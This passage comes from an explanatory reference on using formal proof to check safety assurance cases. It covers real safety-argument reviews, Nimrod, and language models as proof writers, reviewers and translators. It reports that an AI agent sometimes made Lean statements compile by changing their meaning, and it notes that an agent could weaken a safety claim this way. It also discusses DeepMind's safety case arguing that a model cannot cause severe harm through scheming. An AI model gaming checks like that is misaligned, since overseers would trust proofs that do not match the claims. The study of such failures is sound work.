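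Nemouchi and colleagues state that they dealt only with visitor entry. But the top claim in their argument is that Tokeneer satisfies the whole requirement, including the part about guards. The step from the theorem to that claim also depends on the formula correctly expressing the requirement, a claim they did not develop. A reader who saw only the argument could therefore conclude more than Isabelle had proved.

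A follow-up, *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (2020), records who did each piece of work and when. Simon Foster's proof of the theorem about the door, for example, is dated 2 to 10 April 2019. Such records help an assessor trace the evidence, but the validation claim is still an assumption in the argument. The journal version, *Integration of formal proof into unified assurance cases*, lists verification of the Tokeneer security requirements and a modular assurance case among its contributions.

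Tokeneer's history is also a reason for caution. Its original developers used formal methods, and the system passed an independent assessment at a level where the security standard strongly recommends them. Nemouchi and colleagues report that Woodcock and colleagues later pointed out defects in the code and caused abnormal behaviour by testing the system under conditions its designers had not anticipated.

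### Searching for missing evidence

In *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations*, Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez present a tool to prevent an informal fallacy, the omission of key evidence, in arguments that developers followed the process required by a safety standard. Engineers enter the standard's requirements in one file and the planned tasks, documents and staff roles in another, and the software compares the two. For example, if the person in charge of model checking needs training in formal methods and the plan mentions none, the software reports the omission and recommends a correction. Once the engineers have revised the plan, the software generates the argument from it.

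The team illustrated the method on a development plan for the system that controls a spacecraft's orientation and orbit. The method qualifies Graydon's claim that a checker cannot detect missing evidence, because a checker can detect an omission once somebody has listed what the argument needs. But Ul Muram and colleagues go too far when they describe the generated arguments as free from the fallacy of omitting evidence. The software can check whether the plan mentions training, but not whether the employee received it or learned anything. An engineer could remove the warning by typing the missing words into the plan.

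### Two demonstrations from 2026

Language models can now write many of the proofs that used to take experts months, which weakens the objection that formalization takes too much work. They also let researchers try formal methods on more code, and two recent projects found real faults.

*Function Contracts and Beyond* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Accord, a system for verifying libraries written in the programming language C. Language models write a contract for each function, stating what must be true before the function runs and what will be true afterwards. They also write proofs that the code satisfies the contracts, and the theorem prover Rocq checks the proofs. People then judge whether the contracts match what the library is supposed to do. Accord established memory safety, which rules out errors such as reading outside the memory a program may use, for 259 functions in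 seven test cases. Human review took from about ten minutes to eight hours per case.

Li and colleagues use a small library for lists of numbers to show why the human review matters. One contract for the function that adds a number to a list requires only that some list exist afterwards. The code satisfies this contract and Rocq accepts the proof, but a function that emptied the list would satisfy it too. A stronger contract requires the result to be the old list with the new number at the front. Accord can expose some weak contracts by checking whether they support the intended sequences of calls, but people still have to decide whether those sequences are right.

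The team's most useful finding came from real code, a cryptographic library called openHiTLS. Accord generated a contract that restricted the order in which other programs could call certain functions. When people reviewed that restriction, they found that the code could read outside its permitted memory, a fault that has since been fixed. This supports Rushby's view that formalization helps by exposing assumptions. The proof was correct for any program that obeyed the restriction, so a person still had to recognize that the restriction was suspicious.

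In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI coding agents wrote security software in a language designed for formal proof. Every proof succeeded, but the software still contained defects. One was in FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on secret encryption keys, with several security levels. A routine packed two bits of the message into each number, which was correct only at the lowest level. The code had been proved free of run-time errors and had passed the standard tests for the lowest level. Only the tests for the higher levels revealed the mistake.

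Both faults were in software, not in the reasoning of an assurance argument, so they are not evidence of how often such reasoning contains formal errors. They do show that a formal proof can help find a fault in one project and fail to reveal one in another.

### What a tool's own builders can show

A demonstration can show that something is possible. One working example can prove that engineers can express a certain kind of claim in Lean, or that Isabelle can connect a security argument to a theorem. Similarly, the fault Accord found in openHiTLS is enough to prove that such faults exist in real code.

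Demonstrations are much weaker evidence about how often a tool helps. The tool's builders usually choose the example, know the tool better than any customer will, and can rewrite the formulas until the proof succeeds. Testing the software on an error they planted, such as the missing Claim_B, shows that it responds to errors of that sort. It would take a study of engineers and reviewers to find out whether engineers make such errors and whether an ordinary reviewer would have noticed them.

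It can also be unclear why a reviewer found a real fault. Someone who spends eight hours examining the contract for a small piece of software may find a fault because the contract is formal, or simply because they spent so long on so little code. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give other reviewers the same code and the same amount of time, but no contract.

Graydon proposed a comparison for GSN patterns in which one group of volunteers would fill in patterns by hand and review the results, another would use a tool that checks the entries, and researchers would compare the number of defects. For a fair result, people who did not build the tool should run the study and choose the arguments before anyone knows what is wrong with them. They should also count errors made while formalizing, such as writing a rule that forbids goals from supporting other goals.

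## Errors found in real safety arguments

Much of Graydon's doubt about formalization rests on *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, a 2006 paper by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues. Two reviewers read three real safety cases and marked every piece of reasoning that seemed faulty. They recorded 45 faults of seven kinds, and Graydon found that none of the seven kinds was strictly formal.

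### Three industrial safety cases

The researchers came from the University of Virginia and NASA, and included Michael Holloway, whose example Rushby later wrote in PVS. Their earlier studies of failed systems had led them to suspect that bad reasoning was common in safety arguments. They found eight such arguments that were open to the public, and chose three that a reader could follow without expert knowledge:

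- A case from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic in Europe, supports a plan to let aircraft fly with less vertical distance between them. The reviewers read its nine pages of GSN diagrams.
- A Swiss case argues in 22 pages of text that a rock formation called the Opalinus Clay can safely hold radioactive waste for at least ten million years.
- A preliminary EUROCONTROL study sketches a single safety case for the whole of European airspace. The reviewers read two pages of GSN.

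The reviewers worked separately, then agreed on which of their comments described real faults. They took the fault names from Damer's textbook, which covers both formal and informal fallacies.

| Fault | Vertical distance | Radioactive waste | Whole airspace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Misleading or ambiguous language | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Omission of key evidence | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
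| Red herring (an irrelevant premise) | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Hasty generalization | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Fallacy of composition | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 2 | 14 | 45 |

An author uses the wrong reasons when the support has no bearing on the claim. One claim in the vertical distance case, for example, is that there is enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training is valid. Only one of the four supporting statements concerns validity. The other three state that somebody has specified various parts of the training, which would be equally true of a bad design.

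The safety case for the whole airspace contained a fallacy of composition, the argument that the airspace is safe because each region is. This argument did not cover what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next.

Of the 45 faults, 16 were uses of wrong reasons, and 15 of those were the same inference repeated. If that inference is counted once, there were 31 distinct faults, and problems of language were the most common kind.

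### What advocates and critics made of the count

Sokolsky, Lee and Heimdahl, who work on medical devices, cited the review as evidence that "logical fallacies are common in assurance cases" and expected formalization to capture them. Rushby also cited it in support of formalization, noting in 2013 that the reviewers had found logical fallacies in all three cases and had differed considerably over what was wrong. Human review therefore seemed "not particularly reliable", and he suggested that software could make it more precise.

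Only eight of the 45 faults appeared on both reviewers' lists. Part of the difference is harmless, because one reviewer stopped marking the repeated inference after the first few times while the other marked every instance. But even if that inference counts once, they agreed on only five of 31 faults. The reviewer with more training in logic found 24 of the 31, and the other found 12. In the vertical distance case, each reviewer found two examples of misleading language, but they had no examples in common.

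This supports Rushby's view that one reviewer can miss a great deal. It does not show that a proof checker would have found what the reviewers missed, because "logical fallacy" can mean a formal error or an informal one. Graydon examined the seven kinds and concluded that a checker could miss all of them. The definitions of symbols can still be ambiguous, and an author can write a hasty generalization, a wrong reason or a wrong conclusion as a rule. A checker also has no information about which evidence matters or how the parts of a system interact. An irrelevant premise does not affect the checker's result unless an author adds a rule that makes the premise count. Such a rule would also inflate the result of any program that calculates confidence in the argument.

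Graydon's classification is right, but it understates what a checker might contribute. Suppose that somebody translates the airspace argument literally, with this as its only premise:

∀a ∈ Areas, safe(a)

A prover cannot derive `safe(whole_airspace)` from this. The proof stops until the author adds a rule that the airspace is safe whenever every area is. A reviewer can then see the rule and may think of the handovers. Wrong reasons, wrong conclusions, omissions, hasty generalizations and fallacies of composition all leave a claim with too little support, so up to 30 of the 45 faults might stop a literal proof in this way.

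However, a prover would also stop at every reasonable inductive step, such as inferring from a thorough search for hazards that no others exist. The author would have to add rules for those steps too, and a stopped proof does not show which of the new rules are bad. An author who writes side-claims in English has to fill the same gaps without a prover.

Greenwell and colleagues then compiled a checklist of 33 fallacies for safety engineers. They left out formal fallacies such as affirming the consequent because, they reasoned, authors can write a purely deductive argument in a formal language and verify it by machine. Few authors do this, so the omission is not evidence that such errors are rare. A decade later, in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) noted that people still reviewed safety arguments by hand, which required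 expensive expertise. They worked on software to detect the fallacies instead.

### The Nimrod safety case

None of the 45 faults is known to have hurt anyone, but people died after the responsible organizations had accepted the Nimrod safety case. On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board were killed. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he attributed the fire to leaking fuel that touched an exposed hot pipe.

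*The folly of ‘paper safety’*, a summary by the safety consultancy Risktec, traces the danger to design flaws dating from 1969, 1979 and 1989, and describes earlier incidents that could have served as warnings. The defence company BAE Systems and a project team at the Ministry of Defence then spent four years producing a safety case, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave concluded that the case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers", as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

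The inquiry's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, says that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and that nobody had properly assessed hazard H73, the one that proved fatal. It also says that the safety case contained errors of fact, analysis and risk categorisation, and that the people producing it had treated the work as a "tickbox" exercise. The part of the inquiry's report in UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13* adds that managers had not monitored fuel-leak trends or analysed earlier duct failures.

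These faults were mainly factual errors about the aircraft rather than errors in reasoning. If the safety case's writers had used PVS, they would have entered whatever category and probability they believed for H73, and the prover would have used those values.

Software could have helped with the open hazards, since a proof like the one in Rushby's control-system example would have failed at the first of them. But a spreadsheet filter would have found the same hazards, and the people who marked them "Open" already knew about them. A program that blocked the case from being marked complete might have forced somebody to act, or it might have encouraged a hurried engineer to change the label.

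Haddon-Cave examined this case because an aircraft had caught fire, so it isn't evidence of how often accepted cases are this bad. But it shows that a safety case can still describe a system incorrectly after four years of work and independent advice.

### A taxonomy of defeaters

A broader picture of what goes wrong comes from Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*. They searched papers from 2004 to 2024 for safety arguments about machines that software controls, such as drones and medical robots. Many of the papers printed part of an argument but no defeaters, and the team set those aside. After adding arguments of their own about small drones, they had six safety arguments from ten papers. Two researchers separately labelled each defeater, compared their labels and merged them into seven categories:

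| Category | Example concerning a small drone | Subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | The battery has never had a fault, so it is healthy | 18 |
| Context | The pilot miscalculates the length of the mission | 5 |
| Validity of evidence | The wind tests did not include turbulence | 4 |
| Requirements | The interference detector is not sensitive enough | 5 |
| Structure of the system | There is no backup for a damaged transmitter | 2 |
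| Deliberate attack | Somebody jams the radio link | 1 |
| Uncertainty | Random turbulence makes the drone fail to avoid an obstacle | 3 |

Only one of the seven categories is mainly about inference, but it contains 18 of the 38 subtypes. Neither figure gives the share of real errors that concern inference, because the paper does not report how many defeaters fell into each category. The list of fallacies is long partly because Gohar and colleagues borrowed the names from Greenwell's team, who had drawn on philosophy textbooks. Philosophers have classified bad arguments for generations, in more detail than anyone has classified drone pilots' mistakes.

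Most of the 18 subtypes are informal, including faulty analogies and appeals to the wrong authority. Two can show in the form of an argument: arguing in a circle, and mistaking a necessary condition for a sufficient one. The paper's example of the latter is that a drone is safe because it has a system for avoiding collisions. In symbols, this might be

safe ⇒ has_avoidance, has_avoidance, therefore safe

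which affirms the consequent, and a prover would reject it. But the author may instead have meant that any drone with such a system is safe. In that case the argument is valid and its rule is false. A reviewer who has only the English sentence cannot tell which mistake the author made, so any count of formal errors in ordinary prose depends partly on how the reviewer fills in the missing premise.

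One of the clearest examples of an error that software could help find is listed in the paper under requirements rather than logical fallacies. A drone can withstand less interference than its detector checks for. A program could find the conflict if a formal file contained both limits and the rule that connects them. The mismatched probabilities that PVS could detect in Rushby's example are the same sort of error.

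Better records might eventually supply the missing frequencies. In *Defeater Cards* (2026), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues surveyed 46 papers and concluded that engineers still describe and track defeaters inconsistently. They propose documenting each defeater on a standard card that lists who raised it, when and why, which part of the system it affects, and how the engineers dealt with it. Researchers could count these cards across projects if companies were willing to share them.

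### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Six outsiders examined the case, and Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* in April 2026.

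The core of DeepMind's argument is short. Let H mean that the model can cause severe harm in its deployment. Let S mean that it is as stealthy as the most capable humans, and A that it has basic situational awareness, or a working knowledge of its own circumstances. Then:

1. H ⇒ (S ∧ A). Causing severe harm would take both abilities.
2. ¬S ∨ ¬A. The model lacks at least one of them.
3. Therefore ¬H. The model cannot cause severe harm.

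This argument is valid, so a proof checker would accept it. DeepMind supported the first premise with published research and an analogy with human employees, and the second with tests of the model.

#### How the reviewers worked

Six people from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London wrote the review. They had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers relied on public documents.

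They used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield had helped to invent, and proceeded in stages:

1. They studied the method, and then each of them read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts.
2. They examined the purpose and scope of the case and compared its structure with the rules of CAE.
3. They built their own model of the system, with eleven components that included memory, tools, monitors and human overseers. They also made their own analysis of how severe harm could come about.
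4. Two members each took one branch of the argument, questioned every element in it and then criticized each other's findings.
5. Others checked the cited research and judged how strongly the test results supported each claim.
6. The team wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. These attacked the reliance on tests, the reliance on human oversight, and the lack of evidence about how the company manages safety.

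#### Faults in the structure and wording

The reviewers considered the top claim in DeepMind's diagram incomplete. The claim is that "AI model X in deployment Y" could not cause severe harm, without specifying the model or setting. The diagram also doesn't mention that the argument in the text covers only harm through scheming. In the text, the model is described as "almost certainly incapable" of such harm, which is weaker than "could not".

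Several terms had no precise definition, including "severe harm" and both abilities in the argument. To continue, the reviewers defined severe harm themselves as losses of more than a billion dollars, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a deployment or had published it only as research.

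Many steps lacked side-claims, so the case didn't explain why their subclaims were enough. DeepMind had also attached evidence directly to claims without explaining the connection. For example, it gave no argument for its claim that the test tasks reflect the stealth needed in real situations.

The reviewers also objected to the "or" in the second premise. The guidance for CAE discourages arguments in which either of two subclaims is enough, because authors often need both to be confident in the conclusion. The reviewers doubted that severe harm always requires both abilities, and recommended that DeepMind show that the model lacks each of them. The second premise would then become ¬S ∧ ¬A, which is harder to establish, but the first could be weakened to H ⇒ (S ∨ A), meaning only that severe harm requires at least one of the abilities. Both versions of the argument are valid, so DeepMind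 cannot choose between them by logic alone.

Finally, the reviewers listed about twenty defeaters that the case had not resolved. DeepMind had already noted about half of them, such as the small number of human volunteers it compared the model with. It still expected the case to hold for the near future, but did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable.

#### Faults in the premises and evidence

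DeepMind's first premise depends on the claim that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. The diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as evidence. The reviewers found neither, only a short argument that oversight has usually stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company.

The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses the reviewers put at $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty software sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion, so it is a weak example. The CrowdStrike failure refutes the claim as written, but it was an accident, so it has much less force if DeepMind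 meant only deliberate, covert harm. Because the top claim is vague, it is hard to tell whether one of the main premises is false.

DeepMind also described the research it cited as an expert consensus that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness. The reviewers concluded that the papers show only that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. DeepMind did not mention that one of the papers, by Ngo and colleagues, also discusses failures that require no situational awareness. Greenwell's reviewers would probably have called this an omission of key evidence.

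The tests moderately supported narrow claims, such as that the model performed poorly on DeepMind's stealth tasks. They only weakly supported the claims the argument depends on, which are about what the model could do in real use. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests followed essentially the same pattern, so the tests did not provide eleven independent pieces of evidence.

In this part of the review, the reviewers also tried the confirmation measures that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. They reported verbal grades instead of scores because the probabilities were too subjective. The two people who did the work found that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but the results "were not directly useful".

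#### Did the method find the faults?

Barrett and colleagues credit Assurance 2.0 with helping them find important problems, but the review had no comparison group. Many of the concerns were already in the notes from their first, unstructured reading. They had studied the method a week earlier, so it may have influenced those notes, but how much a reviewer noticed also clearly depended on experience with AI and safety engineering. In the structured stages, the reviewers did not return to a few significant doubts from the first reading, including that the case treats scheming as something a model either can or cannot do, when the ability might be partial.

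The reviewers also set out to show that the system was unsafe, and they judged the case as if it had supported a deployment decision, which it may never have done. This approach is sensible for finding faults but a poor measure of a case's overall quality. The reviewers acknowledged that the argument in DeepMind's case was unusually explicit and that its gaps reflect the current state of the field.

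#### Which faults could software have found?

The review's findings are sorted below by what could have detected them, a grouping that is this reference's own. Here, a syntax checker is a program that checks whether a case has all the required parts in permitted places, without interpreting the sentences.

| Fault | What could find it | What a person would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| "X" and "Y" are still placeholders | Syntax checker | Decide which model and deployment the case covers |
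| Side-claims are missing | Syntax checker | Write them and judge whether they are true |
| Evidence is attached directly to claims | Syntax checker | Explain why the evidence supports the claim |
| Key terms have no definition | Syntax checker, if authors must list their terms | Choose suitable definitions |
| Recorded defeaters have no answer | Syntax checker | Answer them, and look for others |
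| Either of two subclaims is enough | Syntax checker, if the rules forbid this | Decide whether the case needs both |
| The claim covers all severe harm, but the argument covers only scheming | Proof checker, if the translation keeps the restriction | Narrow the claim or extend the argument |
| The premise about human oversight lacks support | Informed reader | Look for evidence and counterexamples |
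| The cited research supports a weaker claim | Informed reader | Read the research |
| The tests reveal little about real use | Informed reader | Compare the tests with the deployment |

A syntax checker would have been useful, but it can detect only that something is missing. DeepMind could have passed the check by typing "the tests are adequate" into every empty side-claim. The checker would not have caught the faults in the last three rows, which matter most to whether the conclusion is true.

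A proof checker would catch only one of the errors in the table, and only if the argument is translated faithfully. "The model cannot cause severe harm by scheming" does not imply "the model cannot cause severe harm", so the proof would fail without a further premise that scheming is the only route to such harm. But someone who formalized DeepMind's diagram as drawn would leave out the words about scheming throughout, and the proof would succeed despite not matching the text. The other defeaters on the reviewers' list all challenge the truth of a premise, the choice of a threshold or the strength of the evidence.

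### Small samples and long arguments

The 2006 review found 31 distinct faults, none of them strictly formal, but these were not a random sample of the faults in all safety cases. The researchers used three documents that were public and easy for outsiders to follow, and two of them were preliminary. Companies may keep their worst arguments private, and a confusing case may contain kinds of error that a clear one does not. Even if the sample had been random, formal errors could make up as much as 9% of all faults, at the 95% confidence level.

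Length also affects how easily readers miss errors. In a case of thousands of pages, a claim may conflict with another that a different team wrote hundreds of pages away. A reader is much less likely to miss such a conflict in nine pages of diagrams, or in DeepMind's argument, which has two main branches. These reviews are therefore good evidence that informal faults are common, but they barely test whether reviewers overlook formal errors in long cases. To test that, somebody would have to formalize a complete industrial case that reviewers had already approved and count the invalid steps they had missed.

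## Studies of the people and models that read and review arguments

Graydon predicts that when an argument is written in symbols, fewer people can read it, somebody has to translate it, and reviewers find it harder to judge whether the evidence is good enough. The reviews by Greenwell's team and of DeepMind's case do not test these predictions, because both dealt with arguments in ordinary language. Evidence has to come from studies of the people who write and review assurance cases, and of the language models that have begun to help with both jobs.

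### What practitioners report

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* The interviewees had worked on real cases in industries such as cars, defence and aviation, and had an average of 16 years of experience in assurance. The interviews were about confidence in general rather than symbolic logic, so they provide only indirect evidence about Graydon's predictions.

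All 19 participants relied on review by colleagues or outsiders. Only five described checking at each step of an argument whether the subclaims support the claim above them, the kind of review most likely to expose an invalid step. One participant warned that doing this for every step of a GSN case "can start to get quite labour intensive". If most reviewers skip it, invalid steps could survive, as Rushby suspects. But the questions were open-ended, and some participants may check each step without having mentioned it.

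The most common concern was extra work, which thirteen participants gave as a reason not to use a method for assessing confidence. Some doubted that managers would accept the delay. Twelve complained of inadequate guidance, including research papers whose mathematics they found hard to follow.

These complaints were often about methods that calculate confidence as a number. Only two participants had used one on a real system, and 13 had a negative opinion of them. One imagined telling a regulator that the team was 86% confident and then having to go down "some mathematical rabbit holes" to defend the figure. Diemert and colleagues note that one such method needs four numbers for each node at the bottom of an argument and three for each node above. An industrial case with 500 nodes would need more than 1,500 numbers. A proof checker instead needs a formula for every claim, so engineers who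 had to write the formulas by hand would probably object for the same reason.

Practitioners accept extra work when it finds faults. One of the twelve participants who had used defeaters worked for a company that had produced a safety case for each release of its product. When the team first used defeaters to search its cases systematically for doubts, it found about 25 problems that it had previously missed, about a dozen of them hard to fix. The team may have found some of these problems because it reviewed the cases again, not because it used defeaters. Even so, a similar account of a proof checker used on a company's own cases would be more persuasive than a demonstration on an invented example.

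Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, interviewed nine developers, safety analysts, certifiers and researchers, then asked them to rate the themes that had come up. They rated two benefits of assurance cases highest in importance: communication and a framework for thinking about safety, each at 3.86 on a scale from 1 to 5. One analyst liked GSN because it has only about half a dozen symbols.

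The most serious challenge for participants was navigating and understanding large cases, especially as diagrams, and five participants advised adding text and tables. People who struggle with a few hundred boxes and arrows seem unlikely to find a few hundred formulas easier, though neither study tested this. The next most serious challenge was keeping a case up to date as the software changes. Machine-readable cases could help with that, even without formulas.

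Some of Haley's industrial partners saw no use for the formal outer argument, which was written in symbolic logic. Their reaction is understandable given the example that Graydon reprints from Haley and colleagues, which derives D → H from four premises written with six letters. The proof never uses the premise I → V, but a reader has to work through it to notice this. A tool like PVS, which lists the premises that a proof used, would show it immediately. The partners' remark is an anecdote, but it comes from the people who would have had to read the formulas.

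### Five experiments

Interviews can show that people expect a cost, but not how large it is. In 2015, Graydon proposed measuring five possible effects of formalization with volunteers:

| Effect | Who takes part | What researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Software finds formal fallacies | Some reviewers look only for informal fallacies, others for both kinds | Time taken, and how many formal fallacies people miss |
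| Somebody has to translate the argument | Volunteers turn an informal argument into formulas | Time taken, allowing for practice and for training in formal methods |
| Fewer people can read the argument | Some readers get a formal version, others an informal one | Reading speed and comprehension |
| Software checks the entries in a pattern | Some authors fill in patterns by hand and review the result, others use a tool | Number of defects, and time taken |
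| Evidence becomes harder to judge | Assessors judge the same evidence with and without formalization | Time taken, and how closely assessors agree |

In the experiment on formal fallacies, the reviewers who ignore those fallacies stand in for reviewers whose software has already checked the logic. If they finish sooner than the other group, the difference is the time a checker would save. Researchers should also compare how many informal fallacies each group finds, a comparison Graydon does not mention. If reviewers who don't have to check the logic notice more bad premises, a checker could improve even a safety case that contains no formal fallacies.

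This experiment could be quite small. For example, researchers could plant six invalid steps in an argument and give it to ten reviewers, which makes 60 chances to miss one. If nobody missed any, and the chances were independent, the researchers could be 95% confident that such reviewers miss fewer than about one in 20. That result would seriously weaken Rushby's case, at least for arguments of that length. If reviewers missed half, Graydon's doubts would look much weaker. However, the experiment would not measure how often real authors make such errors, and small differences between groups would be hard to detect if reviewers differed as much as Greenwell's two did.

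Graydon wants the readability experiment to include volunteers from all the professions that use assurance arguments, and a questionnaire about their training. Software engineers usually know some logic, so an average over them would hide the effect that matters most.

No published controlled experiment appears to have made any of the five measurements. Diemert and colleagues summarize five earlier studies of practitioners, from 2008 to 2022, all of which used interviews or questionnaires. They call for controlled experiments on methods for assessing confidence, and explain that researchers rarely get to study complete cases because companies keep them confidential. Confidentiality is less of an obstacle for Graydon's experiments, which could use public documents such as the three that Greenwell's team reviewed.

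### Language models as reviewers

Researchers have tested language models as reviewers more than they have tested formal logic on human ones. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, gave four models the text of four GSN cases: for a driverless car's trajectory prediction, a lane management system, a pump that delivers pain medication and a messaging server. Each review applied one of four criteria from the GSN standard:

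- Argument comprehension: can a reader trace each claim to its evidence?
- Well-formedness: does the case contain errors of syntax, such as loops or unsupported claims?
- Expressive sufficiency: is the wording complete and unambiguous?
- Criticism and defeat: do the premises justify the conclusion, and what might defeat it?

Yu and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt and ran every combination five times, which produced 960 reviews. One person then rated all of the reviews for informativeness, coherence and usefulness, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). With a bare instruction, the models' overall averages ranged from 2.92 to 3.59. With step-by-step instructions and an example of a finished review, they improved to between 1.95 and 2.53. The ratings for usefulness alone, with these fuller instructions, were worse:

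| Model | Comprehension | Well-formedness | Expressive sufficiency | Criticism and defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.80 | 1.90 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.05 | 2.35 | 3.75 | 3.15 |
| GPT-4o | 3.15 | 2.55 | 3.45 | 3.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.90 | 3.55 |

Three of the four models were clearly most useful on well-formedness, where people need them least, because a short program can list every duplicate label and every unsupported goal without missing any. The models missed some and also made things up. In the case for the medication pump, two goals had the label G3. Only one lacked support, but Gemini's review reported that both did.

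On expressive sufficiency, the models' criticisms often concerned documents that the case cited but Yu and colleagues could not supply. An informed human reviewer would know what those documents contained. Graydon's point that nobody can judge from the argument alone whether evidence is adequate also applies here.

The models also scored the cases themselves, but they hardly agreed on the scores. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa somewhat overstates the disagreement because it treats scores of 2 and 3 as just as far apart as 1 and 5. Still, a regulator could not rely on a score that depends so much on the choice of model.

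All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a current model would do. A more lasting weakness of the study's design is that Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the faults in each case, so they could rate how useful a review seemed but not measure what share of the faults it found. Researchers could fix this by planting formal and informal faults in a text and comparing how many of them models and human reviewers find.

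### Turning sentences into formulas

A language model can also translate an argument so that other software can check it. Chen, Deng and Du (2023), in *Trusta*, built an early tool of this kind. It works as follows:

1. The user enters a goal, and a language model suggests subgoals.
2. The model translates the goal and subgoals into formulas, which the user can correct.
3. A solver searches for a situation in which every subgoal is true but the goal is false.
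4. If there is no such situation, the step is valid. Otherwise the solver returns one as a counterexample.

For example, one goal required the response time, which is processing time plus sending time, to be less than 2. When Chen and colleagues loosened the limit on sending time to 1.5, the solver found that a processing time of 0.9 and a sending time of 1.4 would satisfy the subgoals but add up to 2.3. Rushby could detect the same sort of mismatch in the PVS example but had to write the formulas by hand.

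Chen and colleagues tested the translation on 20 sentences about a warehouse robot that carries goods. The model, GPT-3.5, handled most of the sentences with explicit quantities, such as "The maximum running speed of the trolley is 1 m/s", although people often had to rename the variables. It failed on five sentences, including the claims that the robot can "stop safely" and can start braking "at the appropriate time". These were the claims the rest of the argument was supposed to support, and people had to formalize them.

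For the claim that the robot can stop before impact, they wrote

x < s − v·dt

where x is the braking distance, s is the distance at which the robot detects an obstacle, v is its speed and dt is the delay before it brakes. The robot travels at up to 1 metre per second, slows by at least 0.18 metres per second every second, detects obstacles at 3 metres and starts braking within 0.1 seconds. It therefore needs at most 2.78 metres to brake and has at least 2.9 metres available, so the formula holds. But a worker might step out from behind a shelf 2 metres ahead. The solver cannot find that hazard, because whoever wrote the formula had already assumed that every obstacle appears at 3 metres.

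Chen and colleagues report that the tool quickly found subtle problems in industrial projects that people usually miss. They did not give the same arguments to human reviewers, so the claim that people would have missed these problems rests on the researchers' judgement.

AI translation into formal languages has improved greatly since 2023, and the best measurements of it come from mathematics. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. They counted a translation as compiling if Lean accepted it as a well-formed statement, and as faithful if it meant the same as the original. They had two language models grade the faithfulness of each translation that compiled, and checked samples of the grades against human judgement.

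An agent built on GPT-5.2, which could revise its work after seeing Lean's error messages, produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but the graders accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the rejected translations were wrong. Most of the agent's improvement in compiling came from Lean's error messages, but nearly half of the translations gained this way were judged unfaithful. The agent had sometimes got a statement to compile by changing its meaning. An agent told to make a safety proof succeed could change a safety claim in the same way.

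Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, acting as the grader, accepted 83% of single-attempt translations from each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own. Most of the remaining rejections seem to have been the grader's mistakes, since a further review found translation errors in only 4 of the 54. AI models, including Opus 5.5, did that review, though Zhang and colleagues had first checked the method against human labels. Some accepted translations may also be wrong. An expert examined 70 that the graders had accepted from the older agent and found errors in three.

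Some mistranslations are more dangerous than others. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with a theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. For present purposes, a compact set can be a closed interval, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1. The theorem says that some point x in the set has a value at least as high as every other point:

∃x ∀y, f(y) ≤ f(x)

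One faulty translation omits the condition that the set is not empty. The resulting statement is false, because an empty set has no highest point, so any attempt to prove it will fail and somebody may notice the omission. Another faulty translation swaps the first two symbols:

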